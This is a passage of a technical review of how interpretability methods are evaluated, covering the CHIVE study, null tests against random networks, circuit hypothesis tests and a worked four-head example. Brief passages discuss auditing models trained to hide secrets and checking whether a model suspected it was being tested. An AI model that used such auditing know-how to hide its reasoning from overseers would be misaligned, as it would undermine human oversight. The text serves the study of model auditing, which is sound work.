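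They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying to improve on these results. After 78 experiments, its best version reached 82.7% on the car scenario, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and gained slightly less on the other two. The improvements came mostly from better prompts and from checking candidate rules against the examples. The agent also tried attention weights, hidden activations and other sources, but found no new source that helped.

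### CHIVE and natural behaviours

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, presents a system called CHIVE. It looks for unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations, without planting any, and tests what causes them. In one case, Gemma-3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names had misled it, since it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses after the parameters were renamed a and b.

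CHIVE runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour. An AI investigator also writes an explanation, but the answer key is based only on the measured results. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought them worth testing.

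Another AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, with a written description of each active feature

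None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. This held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after another AI had spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

The agent made some use of the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which was a helpful clue. But other outputs missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one, and these errors cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the true claims.

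The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues think such training leaves an obvious trace. For example, a secret word may be active inside the model even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. Looking for oddities is less helpful with a natural behaviour, because its cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

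Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that the tools are useless:

- The test is a stand-in for real use. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, whereas the tools matter most when no such check exists, for example when asking whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.
- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated ones may have clearer representations inside the model.
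- In practice, people often use these tools to find out what a model believed, not what would have changed its answer.
- All three tools read activations. The study excluded steering and activation patching because they come close to running the experiment itself.
- Nobody knows how accurate the predictions could have been, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without trying the edit.

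Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the point about beliefs is weaker than it looks. A report that a model regarded its action as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently if it had not, which is again a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when these tools provide the only evidence.

One could also object that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are few, but they show why a study of such a tool needs to compare it with someone who has read only the conversation.

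The uncertainty about the highest possible accuracy is harder to dismiss. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of many such experiments. The models became much better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, but only about as good as Claude Opus reading the same conversations. That would be expected if most of what is predictable can be predicted from the conversation alone. In a separate test, a model trained on another model's results predicted them as well as that model did, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

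CHIVE's result is compatible with Pando's. Sparse autoencoders failed to help in both studies. Gradients helped in Pando, but CHIVE didn't test them.

### Do rankings transfer?

Planted cases can guide the choice of a method only if the methods that do best on them also do best on natural ones. Software engineers have tested this assumption most thoroughly. For years, they compared fault localisation techniques mostly on faults they had planted themselves, often with a tool that makes small changes to code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

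Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared seven techniques on 310 real faults and 2,995 planted ones. The two sets were unusually well matched because the researchers planted faults in the statements that programmers had changed to fix the real ones, and used the same tests for both. Five techniques, including Ochiai, use only the record of which tests run each statement. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, make small changes to each statement and check how the test results change. The table shows the average position of the faulty statement in each technique's ranked list, as a percentage of the program.

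| Technique | Planted faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| Op2 | 5.03% | 4.76% |
| DStar | 5.10% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Barinel | 5.62% | 4.16% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis fell from first place to sixth and Op2 from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.11. Still, MUSE was last in both, and the four techniques from DStar to Tarantula stayed in the same order relative to each other.

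Pearson and colleagues also retested ten claims from earlier studies that one technique is better than another. Seven of the claims held up on planted faults, but none did on real faults, where four were reversed and the other six differences were not statistically significant. The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain this, because the differences between techniques on planted faults remained significant when the researchers averaged those results down to 310. The rankings on real and planted faults still disagreed when the comparison included only real faults on a single line, which most resemble planted ones.

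Part of the reason is that some planted faults suit Metallaxis and MUSE. If someone plants a fault by changing a + b to a − b, a technique that tries small changes will eventually change it back, and every failing test will pass. Almost no real fault disappears after one such change. Metallaxis also can't alter certain statements, which are involved in about 10% of real faults, so it puts them at the end of its list. These cases make its average score much worse. It still did well on a typical real fault, and it came first when the researchers ranked the techniques on each fault and averaged the ranks.

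Later studies made more use of real faults. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) cites Pearson and colleagues' findings as a reason to do so. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) tested 135 real faults in 13 projects and again found that techniques based on which statements run did better than those that alter statements. Some results hold for both planted and real faults. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) introduced a method for programs with several faults at once, which greatly reduced wasted search effort in 75,000 program versions with planted faults and in 326 with real ones.

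There is less evidence about neural networks, but it gives similar grounds for caution. Activation patching ranked very differently on MIB's known circuit and on GPT-2 small. The tools in CHIVE had helped with planted secrets but did not help with natural behaviours, though the two kinds of study also set different tasks. Even among planted cases, according to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a model's interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology".

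Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that do poorly in Pando's simple setting are unlikely to succeed in harder, realistic ones. This is plausible but not certain, because a rule added in a short burst of extra training may be harder for some tools to detect than one the model learned gradually from a huge amount of text. A poor result on a planted case therefore counts against a method but isn't enough reason to discard it.

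A comparison across the four traditions should plant mechanisms in several ways and avoid any that a competing method could undo. For example, a behaviour that depends on one added connection would suit single lesions, just as a swapped plus sign suits MUSE. Researchers can then copy the matched design of Pearson and colleagues. They could train one copy of a network to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, leave another copy with the grammar it learned by itself, and run every method on both with the same sentences. If the methods rank differently on the two copies, the ranking on the untouched copy is the better guide to natural behaviours.

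## Ruling out chance and rival explanations

Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a natural behaviour to compare theirs with. They can still test whether their method would produce an equally good explanation for a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, and whether a different explanation would fit the real system just as well.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, they then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, several of which formed a cluster inside the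 salmon's brain cavity.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. With 8,064 tests and a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

Bennett and colleagues used two kinds of correction. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The other, which is less strict, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Both were standard features of brain imaging software, but many researchers didn't use them. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 60% to 75% of the studies in each of five journals had corrected their analyses, but only 9 of 42 posters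 at one conference session had.

### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and repeats it on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and correlated many summaries of its activations with whether each review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05, but a correction for multiple tests would remove them, as it did for the salmon.

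Probes are a harder case because they predicted sentiment better than chance even in the untrained model. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "awful" and which with "wonderful". The activations do contain this information, but it comes from the text, and only the probe has learned to connect it to sentiment.

Other methods also return explanations for random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons*, heat maps can still look plausible after a network's weights have been randomised, and searches have found many incompatible circuits in random toy networks. It also cites a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, match an algorithm to a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse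 autoencoders on both trained and random Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, both for how accurately they reconstructed the activations and for how well automatic descriptions fitted the features.

A random network still computes a function, so a heat map can correctly explain that function even though it is useless. The heat map is a false positive only if the researcher claims that it shows something the network learned, such as a representation of sentiment.

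### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons* separates four problems that researchers often group as "fragility". The table illustrates them with the choice between "is" and "are".

| Problem | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A head seems important only because of the sentences in the sample | Repeat the analysis with new sentences, random seeds and settings, and correct for the number of tests |
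| Poor fit | No set of ten heads reproduces the behaviour | Measure the lowest error that any explanation of this kind achieves |
| Several equally good explanations | Head A and head B each reproduce the behaviour alone | Search for a different explanation with the same error |
| Measuring something other than the claim | A probe detects plural subjects, and the researcher concludes that the network computes the subject's number | Check whether the score stays high in a system where the claim is false |

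Two of these applied to the untrained BERT. Its correlations were estimation error, and the probe measured what someone can decode from the activations rather than what the network computes.

*The Dead Salmons* regards the existence of several equally good explanations as the deepest problem, and gives two sources for it. Methods that only predict, such as probes, allow too many explanations because many models fit the same data. The remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to simple probes. Causal methods have the same problem because networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Restricting the explanations doesn't help much there, and the remedy is more informative interventions.

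*The Dead Salmons* argues that many improvements to explanation methods so far, such as limits on probe complexity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods, and that researchers should build better methods instead of adding statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

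### How to run a null test

A null test compares a method's result with the results it gives by chance. It has five steps:

1. Choose a null model that lacks the claimed mechanism but otherwise resembles the real system.
2. Match the size of the explanation, the number of examples and anything else that could affect the score.
3. Run the whole method on the null model, including any search or selection.
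4. Repeat this with B random versions of the null model, and compare their scores with the real one.
5. Correct for the number of claims tested.

The p-value in the fourth step is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are just enough for significance at 0.05, and 100 can give one as low as about 0.01.

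#### Choosing the null model

*The Dead Salmons* applied this test to probes for sentiment in BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than on the random versions only in the middle layers. Their accuracy on the other layers is therefore poor evidence that those layers computed the information, though the layers may still contain it, since much of it is already available from the words themselves.

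In a third experiment, probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variance. The null models kept these embeddings and randomised the later layers, which lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than this, so the trained layers had added to what the embeddings provided. If the null models had randomised the embeddings too, the test could not have separated the layers' contribution from that of the embeddings.

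Shuffling the labels is a null test that takes even less work. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained some probes on sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a normal probe as successful only if its accuracy was significantly higher than theirs, and by at least 5%. This rules out that the probe found a pattern in noise. But it can't show that the network learned anything, because a probe on an untrained BERT can also beat probes trained on shuffled labels at classifying sentiment.

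A network with random weights is often a poor null model for a circuit. It assigns about the same probability to "is" and "are" after plural subjects, so the circuit has no behaviour to preserve, and calculating normalised recovery would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Random circuits of the same size in the trained network are a better comparison.

#### Matching the size and the search

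*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) shows why a chance baseline has to be computed with the same steps as the real analysis. The paper divided 2,000 examples into four groups, looked for attention heads that were active together in each group, and reported the highest of the four clustering scores, 0.191. Smaller groups give noisier scores, and taking the highest of four favours scores that are high by chance. The paper therefore repeated the analysis with ten random divisions into four groups. The highest score from each division averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151.

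The real score is well above the null scores, but the paper's reported probability of 0.00 is too low. With ten random divisions, the formula gives a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Ten more divisions would have brought it below 0.05 if none of them had scored as high as the real one.

Selection can also inflate a score without any multiple testing. Suppose a researcher ranks 144 heads on some sentences, picks the best 15 and reports their effect on the same sentences. Some of the 15 ranked highly partly by luck, so their effect will look too large. Bennett and colleagues describe the same error in brain imaging. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the heads on half of the sentences and measuring their effect on the other half.

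#### Correcting for many tests

If a researcher tests 144 heads at a threshold of 0.05, about seven will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/144 = 0.00035. But a p-value that small requires at least 2,879 null models. The researcher can instead record only the highest score of any head in each null model, and compare every head in the real model with these maxima. This also limits the family-wise error rate, and 20 null models are enough. The heads' scores have to be on comparable scales, or the noisiest head will determine the threshold for all the others.

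Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable when a few false positives would do little harm. Makou and colleagues did so in their study of circuits for copying words. After this correction, 38 of their 160 tests of how the circuits functioned were still significant, including all six comparisons with random baselines.

### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied tests of this kind to six circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr, so their mechanisms were known. Two came from GPT-2 small, one for the names task and one for choosing a later year. The last two came from very small transformers. One is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The other is the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable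 name in the documentation of a piece of code.

They began with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole network should each do better on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the original.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that has no role. To find out how much such a removal matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. A real connection had to matter more than about 90% of the random ones, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

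| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The paper's main text reports that the docstring circuit is minimal, but an appendix reports that it fails and that fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than random ones.)

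The failures on equivalence were clear. The names circuit outperformed the network on 24% of inputs, and the other three natural circuits did so on 3% to 10%. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the connections from the names circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on how well they matched the network.

The passes are less certain, because a circuit passes equivalence or independence when the test fails to find a difference, which is more likely with little data. The induction data came from only 40 passages. The induction, names and docstring circuits all had a measured dependence of 0.001, yet only the induction circuit passed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

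They also ran two easier tests against random circuits, and the natural circuits did much better on these. The names and later-year circuits matched the network significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the network's connections. The other two beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. These results are less impressive than they sound, because a random circuit will almost always lack some connection the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

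In the other easy test, removing each natural circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit failed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network. For the names and later-year tasks, replacing every activation with its value from a paired input did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. Replacing activations with zeros didn't have this effect. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

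They conclude that the natural circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. That seems fair, but the choice of null hypothesis matters a lot, since the names circuit fails all three strict tests and passes both easy ones.

All these tests keep the experimental set-up fixed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit that a search returns, and it offers a search method with stability guarantees. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Makou and colleagues had earlier found that circuits from different text samples worked equally well on each other's data. Changing the examples may therefore matter less than changing the analysis, although the two studies used different models and tests.

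### Several explanations that fit

A circuit can beat every null model and still have rivals. To find out how many, researchers have searched networks small enough to check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with very small MLPs that had learned simple logical functions, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) recounts. They found rival explanations at every stage of the analysis:

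- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without a single error.
- One circuit had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.
- Several different algorithms matched the network perfectly under interventions.
- One algorithm could match the activations in more than one part of the network.

The first two problems affect researchers who find a circuit and then interpret it, while the last two affect those who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

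*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, examines one such network in more detail. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The post scores each circuit by mixing activations from runs on the original input and a corrupted one. Overwriting the circuit's own activations tests whether it is sufficient and necessary, and several circuits scored perfectly on both.

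Overwriting everything outside the circuit instead broke the tie. One score, which the post calls independence, depends on whether the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted values. The other, which it calls completeness in yet another sense of the word, depends on whether the behaviour remains absent when only the parts outside the circuit take their original values. The same set of neurons ranked first on both scores.

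Overwriting the surroundings can give a different result from overwriting the circuit, even though both combine a corrupted circuit with original surroundings, because the network recomputes whatever the researcher doesn't overwrite. For example, if the corrupted circuit isn't overwritten, an original neuron that feeds into it can repair part of it.

Even then, several versions of the winning set of neurons, each with different connections, scored the same. The post concludes that activation-based methods may be unable to narrow them down further, and gives examining the weights as the next step. This is only one tiny network, but a test that can't separate the candidates there is unlikely to separate them in a large one.

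Rival explanations are also common in large models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of several groups of neurons, taken from three families of pretrained language models, on ordinary questions. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A comparison of methods should therefore include high-confidence inputs and report results on low-confidence inputs separately.

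Some of the variety among explanations is harmless, because explanations are rivals only if they imply different results for some experiment. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on the level of detail. For example, "the network finds the subject's number" and "head A copies a plural signal from the subject to the last word" can both be true. The paper proposes testing whether two interpretations are equivalent.

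### Asking more questions

One way to deal with rival explanations is to keep intervening on the network until only one remains. In the network where heads A and B each signal a plural subject, forcing a single head to a value ruled out every explanation except the one involving both heads. Only this approach fits the view that a network implements one true algorithm.

The main difficulty is the number of experiments. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that ordinary interventions systematically miss causes when any one of several is enough to produce the effect, so researchers have to intervene on combinations. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and each combination needs tests on many inputs.

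Researchers also don't know in advance which combinations matter. Suppose the network has a third head, C, that signals a plural only when both A and B are inactive. In normal runs C does nothing, so swapping any one head's activation between sentences gives exactly the results that the A and B explanation predicts. That explanation looks uniquely correct until someone silences A and B together on a plural sentence and the network still writes "are". Researchers can therefore show that an explanation is unique only for the interventions they have tried.

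Interchange interventions are more informative than simple ablations, but *The Dead Salmons* notes that a high score for one hypothesis doesn't rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

### Accepting several explanations

The other response is to treat explanations as tools and accept any that helps people predict and control the system. *The Dead Salmons* takes this pragmatic position, and would have researchers report that either A or B is enough. Researchers could also give each explanation a probability and update it as results come in. Two equally good explanations would then keep similar probabilities, and researchers could next run an experiment for which the two predict different results.

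This approach takes less work, but it means giving up claims about where a mechanism is. A researcher can measure the effect of head A precisely and still have no grounds for calling it the place where the network determines whether the subject is singular or plural. The list of acceptable explanations may be far too long to read, and a partial list depends on how hard someone looked for alternatives. A company that has to submit an explanation to a regulator could choose the most flattering one from the list. Explanations judged by their usefulness still need null tests, because a random explanation could pass the same benchmark.

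The two responses are more similar than they appear, because using an explanation to control a network is also a demanding test of that explanation. "Head A alone" predicts every verb the intact network writes, but an engineer who relies on it to stop the network from writing "are" will remove head A and find that nothing changes. "Either head is enough" correctly implies that both heads must be removed. Accepting several explanations is safe for predicting ordinary outputs, but anyone who plans to change the network should first test the explanations on the kind of change they intend.

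## A worked comparison and how to report it

A system with four parts has only 16 combinations of intact and ablated parts, so a researcher can check every explanation of it by hand. Running methods from all four traditions on such a system shows why they disagree and what a report on the comparison needs to include.

### Two routes to one verb

Suppose that four attention heads, A, B, C and D, each have the value 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. The network writes "are" if A and B both have the value 1, or if C does. Otherwise it writes "is". No later component reads D. The rule is therefore

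(A and B) or C

The behaviour to explain is the choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". On this input, all four heads have the value 1. Ablating a head sets its value to 0, which is also its value on the paired input "The key to the cabinet". Replacing a head's value with zero or with its value from the paired input therefore gives the same result here. The output counts as 1 for "are" and 0 for "is".

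| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probe on each head | All four heads predict the subject's number perfectly |
| Single lesions, or occlusion | 0 for every head |
| Gradient | 0 for every head |
| Restoring one head to a fully ablated network | C 1; the others 0 |
| Shapley values, from multiple lesions or SHAP | C 2/3; A and B 1/6 each; D 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | C 2/3; A and B 1/6 each; D 0 |
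| LIME, with all copies weighted equally and no penalty | C 3/4; A and B 1/4 each; D 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | A, B and C 1/2 each; D 0 |
| Delta debugging, or pruning one head at a time | {C} or {A, B}, depending on the order |
| Static slice | {A, B, C} |
| Dynamic slice, with short-circuit evaluation | {A, B} |

Single lesions find nothing because each route covers for the other. Without C, the network still has A and B, and without A or B, it still has C. The gradient needs a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1, such as

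f = ab + c − abc

The slope is b(1 − c) for a, a(1 − c) for b and 1 − ab for c. All three are 0 when every head has the value 1. These zeros are correct, but they describe only what happens when one head changes and the rest stay on. If a researcher silences C first and then repeats the lesions, A and B each score 1.

Restoring one head at a time finds C but misses A and B, since neither can produce "are" by itself. So running the test in both directions, though usually good advice, isn't enough for this network. A matters only when B is on and C is off. Neither test starts in that state, so changing A alone has no effect.

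### Why two of the methods agree exactly

The Shapley values are averages over the six orders in which A, B and C can be restored to the fully ablated network. D can be left out because it never changes anything.

| Order | Head that changes the output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each.

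Integrated gradients moves all the heads together from 0 to 1. At the value t, the slope is t − t² for both a and b, and 1 − t² for c. Adding up the slopes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each for A and B, and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for C.

To see why the results match, imagine that each head comes back at a random moment between 0 and 1, which puts the heads in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. If A comes back at moment t, it changes the output only if B is already back and C isn't. The probability of this is t(1 − t), which equals the slope for a. Averaging this probability over all moments therefore gives both scores.

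This agreement holds for any formula that contains no squares or higher powers of a variable. Replacing a with a² gives a²b + c − a²bc, which has the same output whenever the heads are fully on or off. The Shapley values stay the same, but integrated gradients now gives 1/6 to A, 1/12 to B and 3/4 to C. Trained networks rarely have the simpler form, so the two methods will usually differ. When they agree, as they do for the original formula, the agreement may follow from the mathematics and isn't independent confirmation.

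LIME's coefficients come from a different average. C changes the output in three of the four combinations of A and B, and A changes it in one of the four combinations of B and C. The coefficients add up to 1.25, so the linear model predicts an impossible output of 1.25 for the intact network.

Responsibility gives another ranking, in which A, B and C each score 1/2, because the smallest sets of heads whose removal makes the network write "is" are {A, C} and {B, C}. By the Shapley value, C is four times as important as A. C does more to produce "are", but someone who wants to prevent "are" has to remove two heads, whichever set they choose.

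### Order, syntax and slices

A search that tries to delete one head at a time ends with {A, B} if it reaches C before both A and B, which happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 16, it ends with {C}.

Even with a fixed order, two versions of delta debugging can return different 1-minimal sets. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D. Zeller's original algorithm first tests A and B together, without C and D. The network still writes "are", but neither A nor B is enough by itself, so the search stops at {A, B}. The simpler version in DD-CAM first deletes A and B. The network still writes "are", so the search continues with C and D and ends at {C}.

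The static slice contains every head in the formula. No later step uses D's value, so the slice rules out D for all inputs, which no other answer in the table does.

The dynamic slice depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the conditions. Many programming languages use short-circuit evaluation, so they skip the second half of an "or" if the first half is true. For "(A and B) or C", the program reads A and B but does not read C. If the programmer had written "C or (A and B)", the slice would be {C}. A transformer computes all its heads on every run, so a dynamic slice of a real network would contain all three.

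### Scoring the sets

The next table shows the results of the usual tests for the sets above, the top two heads by Shapley value (A and B tie, and we use A), and the whole network. The completeness gap is the largest difference between the set and the network after removing the same heads from both.

| Set | Sufficiency | Necessity | Size | Completeness gap | 1-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
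| {C} | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| {A, B} | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| {A, C} | 100% | 100% | 2 | 1 | No |
| {A, B, C} | 100% | 100% | 3 | 0 | No |
| Whole network | 100% | 100% | 4 | 0 | No |

{C} and {A, B} are each sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other can replace it.

{A, C} scores perfectly on sufficiency, because it contains C, and on necessity, because removing it breaks both routes. But it omits B, without which A is useless. Removing C from both the set and the network exposes the omission. The set is left with A alone and writes "is", while the network still has A and B and writes "are". {A, C} therefore shows what to remove to stop the network from writing "are", but it is a poor explanation of how the network writes it.

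No set is both complete and 1-minimal. {A, B, C} includes every head that can matter, but removing any one of them alone doesn't change the output. In their work on the names circuit, Wang and colleagues used a more suitable definition of minimality, which *Evaluating Explanations* restates. A part belongs in the circuit if removing it makes a difference once some group of other parts has been removed. Removing A or B makes a difference once C is gone, removing C makes a difference once A is gone, and removing D never does. {A, B, C} is therefore the only set that is both complete and minimal in this sense. This is the better test for networks with backup parts, although finding the right group to remove can take many runs.

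The single lesions help rule out candidate circuits. If {C} or {A, C} were the circuit, removing C would make the network write "is". If {A, B} were the circuit, removing A would do the same. The lesions contradict all three candidates, leaving only {A, B, C} and the whole network. Omitting the single lesions from the report because they "found nothing" would discard the evidence against every incomplete explanation.

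### What an average would hide

Combining the columns into one score hides differences between the sets. Suppose each set gets one point for each of sufficiency, necessity, completeness and 1-minimality, and the score is the average. {C}, {A, B} and {A, C} all score 0.5, although {C} and {A, B} are working routes and {A, C} combines one route with half of another. {A, B, C} scores 0.75, but so does the whole network, even though citing the whole network explains nothing.

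Changing the weights doesn't help, because the choice of weights then decides the winner. If minimality counts twice, {C}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and the whole network all score 0.6. If it counts three times, {C} and {A, B} come first. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell that the weights decided the result.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, rejects such averages. Its verdict shows which tests have support and which don't, and it rates a claim only as strong as its weakest dimension. This rule is safer because a high score on one test can't make up for a failure on another.

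### Curves, ties and random sets

Comparing rankings at every size shows more than comparing them at a single cut-off. The table compares the top heads by Shapley value with the average for all sets of the same size.

| Heads in the set | Shapley: sufficiency | Shapley: necessity | Random: sufficiency | Random: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
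| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The random column shows that any three heads are sufficient, so sufficiency doesn't count in favor of a particular set of three. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the 100%.

Single lesions and the gradient give all four heads a score of zero, so the heads tie. If the researcher breaks the tie at random, these methods have the same average curve as random sets. If the software breaks it alphabetically, the top two heads are A and B, which are a sufficient set even though the method did not identify them. Alphabetical order would also make two runs agree perfectly, which would look like evidence that the result is reliable.

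The same problem affects trained networks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean. One task was to prove "(p and q) or r" with an irrelevant extra premise. This formula has the same form as the four-head network, but only one route was open because the model received no proof of r. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two networks' top ten attention heads overlapped a great deal when a fixed rule broke ties, but far less when ties were broken at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes not much more than chance. Depending on the tie rule and on whether heads or groups of connections are compared, the same results could support the claim that the two networks share a circuit or that they don't.

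### A baseline without the explanation

An explanation should also help someone predict results that they couldn't have predicted without it. For the four heads, the natural test is to predict the output for all 16 combinations of intact and ablated heads. A person who knows only that the intact network outputs "are" could predict "are" every time and be right in 10 of the 16 cases.

| Explanation | Correct predictions out of 16 |
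|---|---|
| None (always predict "are") | 10 |
| {A, B} | 10 |
| {C} | 14 |
| {A, C} | 14 |
| {A, B, C} | 16 |

The set {A, B} is sufficient and 1-minimal, and the dynamic slice also returns it, but a person using it predicts no better than a person with no explanation. They wrongly predict "is" in the six cases where C is on and A or B is off. These errors make the slice a poor guide to interventions, although it correctly describes what one run of the program used.

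Barez and colleagues propose a similar measure for studies with human participants:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

A participant who applied the explanations perfectly would gain 37.5 percentage points from {A, B, C}, 25 from {C} or {A, C}, and nothing from {A, B}. Real participants may gain less from a correct explanation if they find it hard to use.

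### The finished report

A report on the example could fit into one table, with the scores, curves and predictions above attached.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | "are" rather than "is" after one plural sentence, scored 1 or 0 |
| Parts and replacement value | Four heads, set to 0, which is also their value on the singular sentence |
| Tie rule | Random, averaged over all choices |
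| Scores | Sufficiency, necessity, size, completeness and minimality, each reported separately |
| Comparison at equal size | All sets of one to four heads |
| Baseline without an explanation | 10 of 16 predictions correct |
| Uncertainty | Pruning returned {C} in 16 of 24 orders and {A, B} in the other 8 |
| Cost | No runs for the static slice, 4 ablation runs for single lesions, 4 for one pruning pass, 16 for exact Shapley values |
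| Methods without a ranking | Single lesions and the gradient |
| Not tested | Other sentences, other replacement values, effects on other behaviours |

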